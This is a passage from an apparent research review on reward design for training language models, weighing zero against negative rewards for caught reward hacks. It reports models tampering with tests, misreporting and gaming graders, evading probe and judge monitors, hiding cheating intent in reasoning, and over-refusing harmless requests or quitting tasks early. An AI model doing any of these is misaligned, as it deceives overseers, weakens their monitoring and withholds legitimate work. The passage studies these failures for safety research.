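The results therefore depend on the model being able to solve many of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a true success rate of about 78% when the team removed the hacks from the imitation data. In groups where no legitimate attempt succeeds, a hack that earns 0.25 still has a positive advantage.

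The same condition helps explain why light penalties failed in the run_tests() exercises. Even a perfect monitor that subtracts 1.5 from the reward would discourage hacking only in groups where more than half of the honest attempts succeed. Qwen3-4B solved only about 35% of the exercises when hacking usually began.

Khalifa and colleagues didn't test subtracting 1 from a hack's reward, which would be a zero scheme, or subtracting anything larger. They describe subtracting 1 as training on the true reward, which requires an exact check of every answer, whereas smaller subtractions need only a program that detects edited files. But the same program could set a hack's reward to 0 as easily as to 0.25, so the zero scheme would have required no extra checking in this environment.

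The team also tried warning the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test. This reduced hacking faster than the subtractions did, but a strict warning cut the true success rate to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. The subtractions also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge model identified as cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

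*Countdown-Code* is good evidence that lowering the reward for hacks can stop them. It can't show whether the model would learn to hide them, because nothing the model did could fool the detector.

### Monitors that make mistakes

Wong and colleagues ran two rounds of experiments on the run_tests() exercises with monitors that can be fooled. The first, from December 2025, used five monitors: a perfect one, two simulated ones that were right 90% and 70% of the time, a probe and a judge model. For each monitor, the team trained three models with a penalty and three with screening. The penalty subtracted the standard 3.0, which gives a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure, so the first round compared a zero scheme with screening.

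Hacking rose above 20% in one of the 15 runs with a penalty and in four of the 15 with screening. The team concluded that penalties were better at preventing hacking, but if the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, a gap this large would still appear about a third of the time. Screening did less damage to what the model learned. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

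The first round also showed early signs of monitor evasion. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten and last ten steps, while it changed little in the other runs. The team had too few runs to tell whether evasion had caused the hacking.

The second round, in the 2026 paper, used ten runs per setting and trained each model for 400 steps instead of 200. In most runs with an ordinary probe or judge and the standard subtraction, the model still learned to hack. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained with the loophole closed.

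With these monitors, giving a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure didn't reliably stop hacking. The reward value wasn't the only cause, since simulated monitors with random errors did better with the same subtraction from the reward. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger subtraction would have made up for the real monitors' mistakes.

### What a heavier penalty did

To find out, the team varied three things. They set the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for passing the tests, so a successful hack scored above, level with or below an honest solution that compiled but failed the tests. They changed the threshold at which the monitor flags an output. They also compared screening and the ordinary penalty with a graded penalty, which grows with the monitor's score instead of applying only above a threshold.

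They summarise the strength of each penalty in one number, the monitor reward dominance, which compares the penalty with the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps:

$$D = \operatorname{avg}_{t_0 \to t_{20}} \left( \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|} \right)$$

Suppose the model solves 20% of the exercises at the start and nearly all of its code compiles, so the average reward before any penalty is 1.1. At the standard weight, a judge that flags 3.5% of outputs subtracts 0.105 on average, giving a dominance of about 0.1. For a probe that flags 40% of outputs, the dominance is about 1.1, so the penalty removes about as much reward as the task provides.

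Nearly all flags this early in training are false positives, so the dominance measures how much reward honest outputs lose. A designer can raise the dominance with a larger penalty or a less precise monitor. This makes it an imperfect guide for choosing between zero and negative reward.

Higher dominance correlated with fewer runs that hacked or broke down (−0.65). Light penalties and monitors that caught few hacks didn't reduce hacking. Heavier penalties were more effective, which supports rewarding hacks less than honest failures. However, the correlation also reflects changes in the monitor's threshold and the kind of penalty.

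Higher dominance also went with more evasion. For probes, Wong and colleagues measure evasion as representation drift, the change in the probe's score when the same outputs are run through the trained model instead of the original. The probe scores the model's internal activations, so a lower score for the same text, or negative drift, means that training has made the activations less informative to the probe. The correlation between dominance and drift was −0.24. Dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift, compared with 42% of the variation in how often runs hacked or broke down, so heavier penalties had a clearer effect on hacking than on evasion.

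The graded penalty at double weight produced the worst results. Four in ten of these runs degenerated, meaning the model solved less than half as many exercises as before training but didn't hack in the ordinary sense. It stopped attempting the exercises, and the monitor no longer flagged its outputs. The team counts this as a form of monitor evasion.

The rewards explain why this happened. The graded penalty is 6.0 times a score between 0 and 1, so even an output with a moderate score loses a lot of reward. At the start of these runs, the average penalty was close to 3.0, the reward for passing the tests, which implies an average score of about 0.5. The table assumes that correct solutions and honest failures both get this average score.

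| Output | Reward before the penalty | Monitor's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest failure that compiles | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Code that compiles but doesn't attempt the exercise | 0.5 | About 0 | About 0.5 |
| Successful hack with the highest score | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

Code that attempts nothing earns as much as a correct solution and far more than an honest failure. The hack earns at least as much as the honest failure, even though the designer doubled the penalty to make it earn less. These breakdowns are therefore evidence against penalising every output in proportion to an unreliable score, but we can infer less from them about a fixed negative reward that applies only to flagged outputs.

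Degeneration occurred in only 12 of the 670 training runs for the paper. Two of those runs used partial credit for tests passed, which can cause a similar collapse even without a monitor.

### Evasion without hacking

In one run with a sensitive probe and a penalty, the model never learned to hack, yet it still became harder to monitor. The probe flagged about 60% of outputs at first, all of them false positives, and almost none by the end. It also became worse at detecting real hacks, and the share it caught of known hacks from other runs fell from 89% to 48%. The training outputs alone would have shown only the drop in false positives, which looks like an improvement.

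The penalty had favored lower probe scores even though the model wasn't hacking. If the model had later found a loophole, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks. Judged by its hacking rate alone, this run would have looked like a success, so Wong and colleagues recommend also tracking drift during training.

This run also suggests why screening helps with probes. A penalty that falls on many honest outputs keeps pushing the model towards lower probe scores, and screening removes most of that push by leaving those outputs out. In the coding experiments, screening eliminated representation drift, but some models still learned to hack by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start.

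Screening brought no benefit with judges. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but false positives may account for part of it. The standard judge flagged only 3.5% of honest outputs, so false positives created little pressure for screening to remove. The larger problem was hacks that the judge missed, and these earned full reward under both methods.

A second monitor that is not used in training could reveal evasion, but this seems to work better for probes than for judges. Drift was strongest at the network layer that the training probe read, and a probe on a distant layer showed little or none. Judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the training judge, so auditing the model with a different judge may give false reassurance.

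The team trained a probe on outputs from three earlier runs that had learned to hack, then used it as a penalty. This suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The repeats showed no drift, but in the new runs drift averaged −0.32, about the same as with the ordinary probe. Training a monitor on examples of a hack can therefore stop the hack without stopping evasion.

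### Easier problems and other kinds of gaming

Models trained on the easier exercises hacked less often and started later. The team continued those runs to 800 steps to check whether the easier set had only delayed hacking. The hacking rate and the share of problems solved hardly changed, so the benefit wasn't just a delay. Even among models that learned to hack, those trained on the easier set solved about four percentage points more test problems.

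The paper also tests its advice in two environments where the gaming looks more like an ordinary wrong answer. In the first, the model answers medical questions, and some patients suggest a wrong diagnosis. The flawed grader gives 0.5 for agreeing with them, 1 for the correct answer and 0 for other wrong answers. The penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, so agreeing with a wrong diagnosis earns −0.5 when caught. This negative total makes it a penalty scheme, unlike the standard penalty in the coding exercises.

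At first, the negative reward didn't reduce hacking with the ordinary probe and reduced it only somewhat with the ordinary judge. In earlier tests, the probe had caught just 18% of hacks and the judge 14%. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis earns $0.5 - d$ on average, where $d$ is the share of hacks the monitor catches, so the monitor has to catch more than half of them before other wrong answers become the better choice.

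| Monitor | Hacks caught | Average reward for a hack | Reward for another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 14% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ordinary probe | 18% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Probe with a lower threshold | 75% | −0.25 | 0 |

The last row leaves out false positives, which matter here because the sensitive probe also flagged 48% of legitimate answers. The team paired this probe with screening instead of a penalty, and with easier questions. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw, and performance dropped by only 1.2 points. Each change, including screening, contributed to the result. With the judge, the team kept the penalty but used a more capable model, a lower threshold and the easier questions. Hacking fell by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

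In the other environment, models write a short biography and learn to invent facts because the grader gives too much credit for detail. Neither ordinary monitor helped, but a better judge with a lower threshold and a penalty reduced hacking by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only about nine points, and screening made the result slightly worse, so screening is not always the better choice with a probe. Neither method worked well with this probe, which had caught 68% of hacks in earlier tests but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

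### Why the advice changed

After the first round, the team favoured penalties over screening as a way to prevent hacking. The 2026 paper recommends screening instead of penalties when the monitor is a probe. It doesn't explain the change, but several differences between the experiments could account for it.

The first-round monitors were built with more information about the hack. The team had trained the probe on examples of tampering with the tests, and the judge's instructions described such tricks. A penalty based on that probe kept hacking at zero. In the second round, the team trained the ordinary probe on general examples of deceptive text and gave the judge only a broad description of reward hacking. These monitors are closer to what a developer would have before discovering a loophole, and they failed more often.

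Unlike the first round, the second also measured representation drift. A penalty can look successful if judged only by how often the trained model hacks, as the run without hacking shows. Counting drift strengthens the case for screening, even where screening and penalties reduce hacking equally.

The larger number of runs also mattered. With a perfect monitor, none of the three screened models in the first round learned to hack on a large scale, but four of ten did in the second. These results are compatible, because if the true rate were 40%, three runs in a row would show no large-scale hacking about 22% of the time. Still, the later evidence is less favourable to screening on its own.

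*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also uses Qwen3-4B with a test-overwriting task and a medical one, but reports a more hopeful result. Its best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and didn't significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues, however, conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. Their evidence comes from one small model, and a larger one might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

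### Subtracting only the part of the reward that comes from gaming

All of these penalties apply to a whole output. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the part of the reward that encourages gaming. It studies models trained with a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model may give too much credit for length or caution. Overly long or cautious answers aren't off-task in the way that tampering with a test is, so the study is only indirectly relevant to the choice between zero and a negative reward.

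The method starts with a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. By comparing its answers with those of the model before this training, the team estimates what the training rewarded. They then split the estimated reward into many small features, such as repeating a point or using a stock phrase of refusal. A feature counts as hacking if it adds to the reward on known examples of gaming and does so at least two standard deviations more than usual. The total reward is then the sum of a clean part and a hacking part:

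$$\hat{R} = \hat{R}_{\text{clean}} + \hat{R}_{\text{hack}}$$

Beigi and colleagues compare training on the clean part of the reward alone with training on $\hat{R}_{\text{clean}} - \eta \hat{R}_{\text{hack}}$, where $\eta > 0$ sets the size of the penalty. Using the clean part alone resembles a zero scheme, because gaming earns nothing. Subtracting the hacking part makes an answer with hacking features score lower than an otherwise equal answer without them. A third version raises the penalty while hacking is above a chosen ceiling and lowers it once hacking falls below it.

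| Measure | Original reward | Hacking part removed | Hacking part subtracted | Adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Gap between measured and true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

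Removing the hacking part brought most of the improvement, and subtracting it brought a further, smaller improvement on every measure. This supports going below zero when the designer can identify what makes an output bad. Subtraction keeps the credit for an answer's good parts, whereas penalizing a flagged program also makes its sound code less likely. The adjustable version did nearly as well without the designer having to choose $\eta$ in advance, which may help when the right penalty size changes during training.

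Like the monitors, this approach can't target a kind of gaming that nobody has yet identified, because it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking.

### Wider effects of hacking, and penalties on stated reasoning

The risk of evasion a designer should accept depends partly on what happens if hacking continues. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also behaved badly elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues list the effects as pretending to share the developer's aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code meant for safety research. A run with a penalty for hacking showed no such rise in broader misalignment.

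That result is a strong reason to stop hacking during training, but it doesn't favour a particular reward value. If the benefit came from the model never learning to hack, giving zero reward or closing the loophole might have worked equally well, provided it also prevented that learning. The penalty worked with a monitor that reliably identified the hacks. A penalty that misses some hacks offers less assurance, because the model still learns from them.

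The clearest warning about concealment comes from penalising a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before their final output. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised such signs in a model that repaired software. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating at a high rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

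The main problem there was that the penalty depended on the monitor reading the model's stated intentions, which a model can leave out without changing its actions. Setting the reward to zero would create the same incentive to leave them out, since a hack with innocent-looking reasoning would still earn full reward. A negative reward would strengthen that incentive. A rule that checks whether a program defines run_tests() is harder to evade this way, because the model has to remove the line that makes the hack work.

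Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor may not fully prevent penalties from making that reasoning less revealing. Wong and colleagues cite later work which found that this can happen even when penalties are based only on final outputs. Their own experiments can't show whether this happens, because they trained Qwen3-4B to answer without a chain of thought.

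## Whether penalties make models decline, refuse or stop early

A model can avoid a penalty by not attempting the task. Suppose an output that declines the task earns 0, the same as an honest failure, and the monitor never flags it. If flagged outputs are penalized, declining can earn more than trying, because the monitor flags some honest attempts by mistake. This can't happen if the lowest possible reward is 0.

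Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, here the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags. The other symbols are those of the deterrence calculation: $R$ is the reward for a success, $p$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $d$ the share of hacks that the monitor catches and $-P$ the reward for any flagged output. If the monitor flags honest successes and honest failures equally often, an honest attempt earns on average

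$$(1-f)pR - fP$$

and declining earns more when

$$P > \frac{(1-f)pR}{f}$$

With $R=1$ and both $p$ and $f$ at 5%, the limit on the penalty is 0.95. Under a larger penalty, a model that keeps trying loses reward on average, even if it never cheats. Honest attempts that accidentally break the required format have the same effect as mistaken flags, so they count toward $f$ too.

The penalty still has to be large enough to deter hacking. Once false positives lower the return on honest work, the deterrence condition becomes

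$$P > \frac{R\,\big(1-d-(1-f)p\big)}{d-f}$$

In the same example, if a monitor catches 90% of hacks, any penalty between about 0.06 and 0.95 makes honest work the best choice. If the monitor catches 50%, honest work beats hacking only when the penalty is above about 1.01, and by then honest attempts earn less than 0. No penalty makes honest work the best choice with that monitor, because hacking has the highest average reward when the penalty is below 1 and declining does when it is above 1.

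A workable range exists only if

$$\frac{(1-f)\,p}{f} > \frac{1-d}{d}$$

$R$ cancels out, so a larger reward for success can't create a range of workable penalties where there was none. Only a better monitor or a higher solve rate can. The table applies these formulas to the monitors that Wong and colleagues measured before training, with $R=1$ and a solve rate of 5%. The last column gives the solve rate above which some penalty would work.

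| Monitor | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Solve rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, high threshold | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.4% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 1.07 | 0.47 | 10.2% |
| Probe, low threshold | 0.19 | 0.08 | 9.0% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 0.44 | 1.38 | 1.8% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.7% |

At a solve rate of 5%, both judges leave a workable range, but none of the three probe settings does. Changing the probe's threshold doesn't help much, because it moves both limits of the range in the same direction. The problem is confined to hard exercises, since every monitor in the table leaves a workable range at a solve rate of 35%. Screening avoids the problem by keeping flagged attempts out of the update, so they don't lower the return on trying.

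Subtracting a fixed amount $s$ from the reward for flagged outputs, instead of replacing that reward, requires a monitor with fewer false flags. An honest attempt earns $pR - fs$ and a hack earns $R - ds$. Deterring hacks requires $s > R(1-p)/(d-f)$, and keeping honest attempts worthwhile requires $s < pR/f$. Both can hold only if $f < pd$. At a solve rate of 5%, even a monitor that catches every hack must flag fewer than 5% of honest attempts. The Kimi K2.5 judge flags 4.7% and would have to stay below 4.35%, so it narrowly misses this requirement, though it easily meets the corresponding one when the designer replaces the reward.

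These are averages over many outputs, and GRPO compares only the outputs in one group. Suppose a group of eight contains seven honest failures, one of which the monitor flags by mistake, and one output that declines. The seven unflagged outputs each get an advantage of +0.38, so declining is reinforced no more than an unflagged honest failure. Declining becomes more common only because the monitor flags some attempts and no declines, so the change is gradual. Training also can't reinforce declining unless the model sometimes declines.

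The clearest case of opting out in experiments on off-task outputs comes from the run_tests() exercises, which some models stopped attempting under a double-weight graded penalty. That penalty fell on honest and dishonest outputs alike, which corresponds to a very high $f$. In the penalty-only run in *RLVP*, task success fell to zero. That run corresponds to $R=0$, where success earns no reward, so any penalty makes inaction the better choice. Both conditions are much more extreme than a moderate penalty from an accurate monitor.

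### How sure a model has to be before it answers

Research on abstention mostly uses a harsher scheme, in which every wrong answer earns a negative reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-c$ and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q - c(1-q)$ on average, so it is better than abstaining only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of $c=0$, any guess is worth making. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

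In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the rule in reverse, proposing that a benchmark choose a confidence target $t$, deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake and state both in the question. (Their list pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

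Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because no single model can be best at an unstated one. A cautious model does well if mistakes carry a heavy penalty and badly if they carry none. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust to each level. They propose this for evaluations and don't train a model on it. A designer could apply the idea to training, though, by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt, so that the model has a reason to adjust its caution to the penalty instead of settling on one level.

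The threshold for off-task penalties is much lower. An honest failure earns 0 there, the same as declining, so a model loses nothing by being wrong and only risks a flag. Rearranging the opt-out inequality, trying is worthwhile whenever

$$p > \frac{fP}{(1-f)R}$$

If 5% of on-task attempts are wrongly flagged as off-task and the penalty is 1, the model needs a solve rate of about 5% for attempting a task to be worth as much as declining it. If every wrong answer received that penalty, it would need 50%. Penalizing wrong answers in experiments therefore causes more abstention than a penalty for off-task outputs is likely to cause.

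### What happened when abstaining earned zero

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, gives 0 for abstaining, while the comparison scheme gives −1. Both schemes give 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't compare zero with a negative reward for errors. It also doesn't involve off-task outputs.

In the main tests, the model received factual questions from the CRAG benchmark along with retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering is the better choice when the model's confidence is above $(1+a)/2$. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

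| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as the rule predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 lowered the share of wrong answers by about 20 percentage points and the share of correct answers by less than four. Raising it again to 0.5 was less worthwhile, because 6.1 of the 9.7 points of added abstention came from correct answers. That proportion, 63%, is about what one would expect if the model had begun to withhold answers it is between 50% and 75% sure of, although these are separate runs and the match may be partly luck.

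TruthRL's scheme lost more correct answers on harder questions. On MuSiQue, where each question takes several steps of reasoning, Llama gave 15.9% wrong answers after training with TruthRL's scheme and 73.7% with the comparison scheme. But it also gave fewer correct answers, 15.0% against 26.1%, and abstained on about 69% of the questions. Before training, it got 12.5% right. Qwen2.5-7B got 8.4% right with TruthRL's scheme, against 22.8% with the comparison scheme and 11.5% before training. Which scheme is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and someone who wants as many correct answers as possible would choose the comparison scheme. The team's truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also the average reward under TruthRL's scheme, so it was bound to favour a model trained that way.

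GRPO applies the confidence rule with the model's success rate on the prompt in place of its confidence. An abstention that earns 0 has a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is below 0, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group of eight with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets +0.30. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, each gets −0.30. A group can therefore favour abstention even if it contains a correct answer, although Wei and colleagues describe any such group as discouraging abstention, and abstention did become rarer in those groups over training. For a general penalty $c$, training favours abstaining when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below $c/(1+c)$.

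This helps to explain why TruthRL didn't make the model abstain often on every kind of question. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems it hadn't trained on, it abstained only 2.7% of the time and got slightly more problems right than before training (84.6% against 83.0%).

The picture changed when the team replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule. The trained model then gave wrong answers to 3.6% of CRAG questions and correct answers to practically none, and abstained on the rest. Wei and colleagues put this down to the rule's coarser signal, which misses partly correct answers and small differences between errors. The opt-out arithmetic suggests how that could lead to near-total abstention. If the grader rejects a share $m$ of correct answers, answering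 earns $2q(1-m)-1$ on average, and the model needs

$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}$$

When $m$ is 30%, the confidence a model needs for an answer to be worth giving rises from 50% to 71%. When $m$ is 50% or more, no answer is worth giving, however sure the model is. A fixed rule that expects one exact wording could easily reject half or more of the correct answers. A monitor with too many false positives fails in the same way, and this is the part of the TruthRL results that carries over best to off-task outputs.

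### Paying for a justified stop

A designer may want an agent to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognising broken tasks requires a grader that can identify those tasks. Wei and colleagues applied a version of this reward to factual questions. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and, if none was correct, marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge. During training, abstaining on a marked question earned 1 and any other response earned −1.

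Adding this to TruthRL's scheme lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7 and raised the share of wrong answers from 19.4% to 21.9%. The team attributes this to the marks staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. A model that had learned to answer a marked question would lose reward for answering it correctly. Agents also improve during training, so a list of impossible tasks drawn up at the start would become outdated.

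Another approach leaves out the exit. In *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, the model always answers and also states its confidence $q$. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the reward, which comes from earlier work by Damani and others, as

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

A fully confident answer earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the model does best by stating exactly $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. This is never negative, so an honest guess on a hard question earns at least as much on average as declining. The method suits questions with checkable answers. It helps little with off-task conduct, because an agent that overwrites the tests does the same damage whether or not it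 is confident.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal looks like another form of opting out. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer. Penalties for harmful answers seem a likely cause but not the only one, because over-refusal also appears in training that uses no rewards.

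Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied supervised training, where the model imitates a refusal for each harmful prompt and a helpful answer for each harmless one. Every label is correct, and no output receives a negative reward. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that gradients from harmful prompts closely resemble one another, so they add up in a few directions, while gradients from harmless prompts are scattered.

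The trouble comes from harmless prompts that sound risky. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing such a prompt minus that of giving the helpful answer, $\bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$ the average gradient from harmful prompts, and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or help on the harmless prompt. A training step on harmful prompts with learning rate $\eta$ changes $m$ by approximately

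$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar{g}_{\text{harm}} \big\rangle$$

Chen and colleagues found that the harmful gradients resemble $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$, which tends to make this quantity positive. Learning to refuse a dangerous request therefore raises the odds of refusing a harmless one that sounds similar. The same kind of spillover through shared parameters explains why the agent unlearned how to descend stairs after trying to do so in the wrong places.

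Their remedy has two steps, neither of which changes a reward. The first finds the few gradient directions that harmful prompts share and removes them from the updates for harmless prompts that sound risky. The second adds a training objective that keeps the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. They report a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14% compared with the next-best method, with slightly better safety.

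Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse too much when no reward is negative. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) score answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for safety, and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. A flat refusal scores close to 1 on every harmful prompt, so they mix harmless prompts into the training data to keep the model from refusing everything.

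Whether a model learns to over-refuse can depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in training. Suppose a model can't tell the two apart, and a share $h$ of the training prompts is harmful. Refusing earns 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one. Answering earns 0 on a harmful prompt and, say, 0.5 on a harmless one. Refusing every prompt then earns more on average than answering every prompt whenever $h$ is above one third, even though none of the rewards is negative. Shifting the rewards on harmful prompts from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 would leave a GRPO update unchanged, so whether a scheme uses negative rewards is a poor guide to whether it will cause over-refusal.

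A penalty can help if it applies to refusals of harmless prompts. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward $r_a$ for refusing a harmful prompt and subtracts the same amount for refusing a harmless one. Answers to harmless prompts earn a bonus if they are more helpful than the group's average, and below-average answers get none. In the toy case, with $r_a=1$ and an average bonus of 0.5, refusing every prompt earns more reward than answering every prompt only if more than 60% of prompts are harmful, compared with a third before. Zhang and colleagues report that after fewer than 200 steps of PPO training, their models refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones.

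The refusal check matches the answer against a list of phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". An evasive answer that avoids those phrases escapes the deduction, though it earns no helpfulness bonus unless it scores above the average. The model therefore has an incentive to stop refusing and some incentive to be useful, but it may still learn to give vague replies.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give bare refusals a lower reward on harmful prompts too. They add four scores: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful, such as safe advice on the underlying problem. A curt refusal can do well on the first three but lose points on the fourth. Sun and colleagues report much lower over-refusal in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.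 They also train on benign and reasoning tasks and adjust the safety gradient where it conflicts with reasoning, so the reduction can't be attributed to the usefulness score alone.

Kim and Kumar blame shallow reasoning. They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning seldom explored a harmful reading of the request, and that when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too. They therefore reward the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for giving a safe answer afterwards. When they used a single reward for the whole output, the harmful reasoning kept growing and spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training stable. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the open models of similar size they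 compared it with. However, the method produces an unusual amount of harmful text in the reasoning, so a developer who monitors that reasoning for signs of misconduct might not want to use it.

Beigi and colleagues also found that subtracting reward for features such as stock refusal phrases reduced over-refusal slightly more than removing the credit for them did. So there is little evidence that negative rewards in themselves cause over-refusal. The spillover that Chen and colleagues describe could still affect off-task training. An agent that learns not to open network connections on tasks that forbid them may become reluctant to open them on tasks that allow them. A zero reward carries the same risk, because it also makes the forbidden action less likely whenever another output in the group succeeds.

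### Why a cost per step makes stopping attractive

An agent can also start a task and give up too soon. This can happen when the designer charges for each step, for example to save computation or discourage needless tool calls. Suppose the designer adds a constant $k$ to the reward at every step. A run of $T$ steps that would have earned $G$ now earns

$$G + kT$$

If every run has the same length, the extra term is the same for all of them and doesn't change how they rank. If the agent can choose when to stop, a positive $k$ rewards longer runs and a negative $k$ rewards shorter ones.

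If an agent needs 20 steps for a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.02 per step makes its average reward −0.10, while quitting after one step gives −0.02. Persisting has the higher average reward only if the penalty is below about 0.016 per step. If each further step has a probability $\lambda$ of completing the task and earning a reward $R$, continuing is worthwhile only when $\lambda R$ exceeds the per-step penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.02, an agent with a 5% chance per step should continue, and one with a 1% chance should give up. The penalty therefore discourages persistence most on difficult tasks, where it matters most.

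In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of early stopping for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises total future reward. They define death as the point where the agent stops receiving observations and rewards, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and the agent avoids any action certain to cause it. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, makes death the best outcome. When every reward is negative, the agent takes an action that causes immediate death if one is available.

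Adding a constant to all rewards normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it doesn't, because the reward after the episode ends stays at 0. Martin and colleagues note that this effect depends on leaving that reward implicit. A designer who models the end state explicitly can give it any appropriate reward, including one that shifts with the others.

A penalty on each step gives a language model the same incentive to stop early as the agents in these proofs, although those agents can't exist on a real computer and a model that ends its answer isn't seeking its own destruction. An agent that stops at step 5 of a possible 20 avoids 15 penalties. One remedy is to apply all 20 penalties to every run, but this removes the incentive to finish quickly along with the incentive to quit. Another is to apply the remaining penalties only to runs that stop before completing the task, so that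 stopping sooner improves the total reward only when the task is done. However, this would also penalize an agent for stopping when the task is impossible, even though stopping early is then the right choice.

GRPO can make even a tiny penalty matter. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, and each step carries the same penalty. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty per step is 0.1 or 0.001. When every attempt in the group fails, training therefore favours the one that stopped earliest.

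### Discounting success instead of charging for steps

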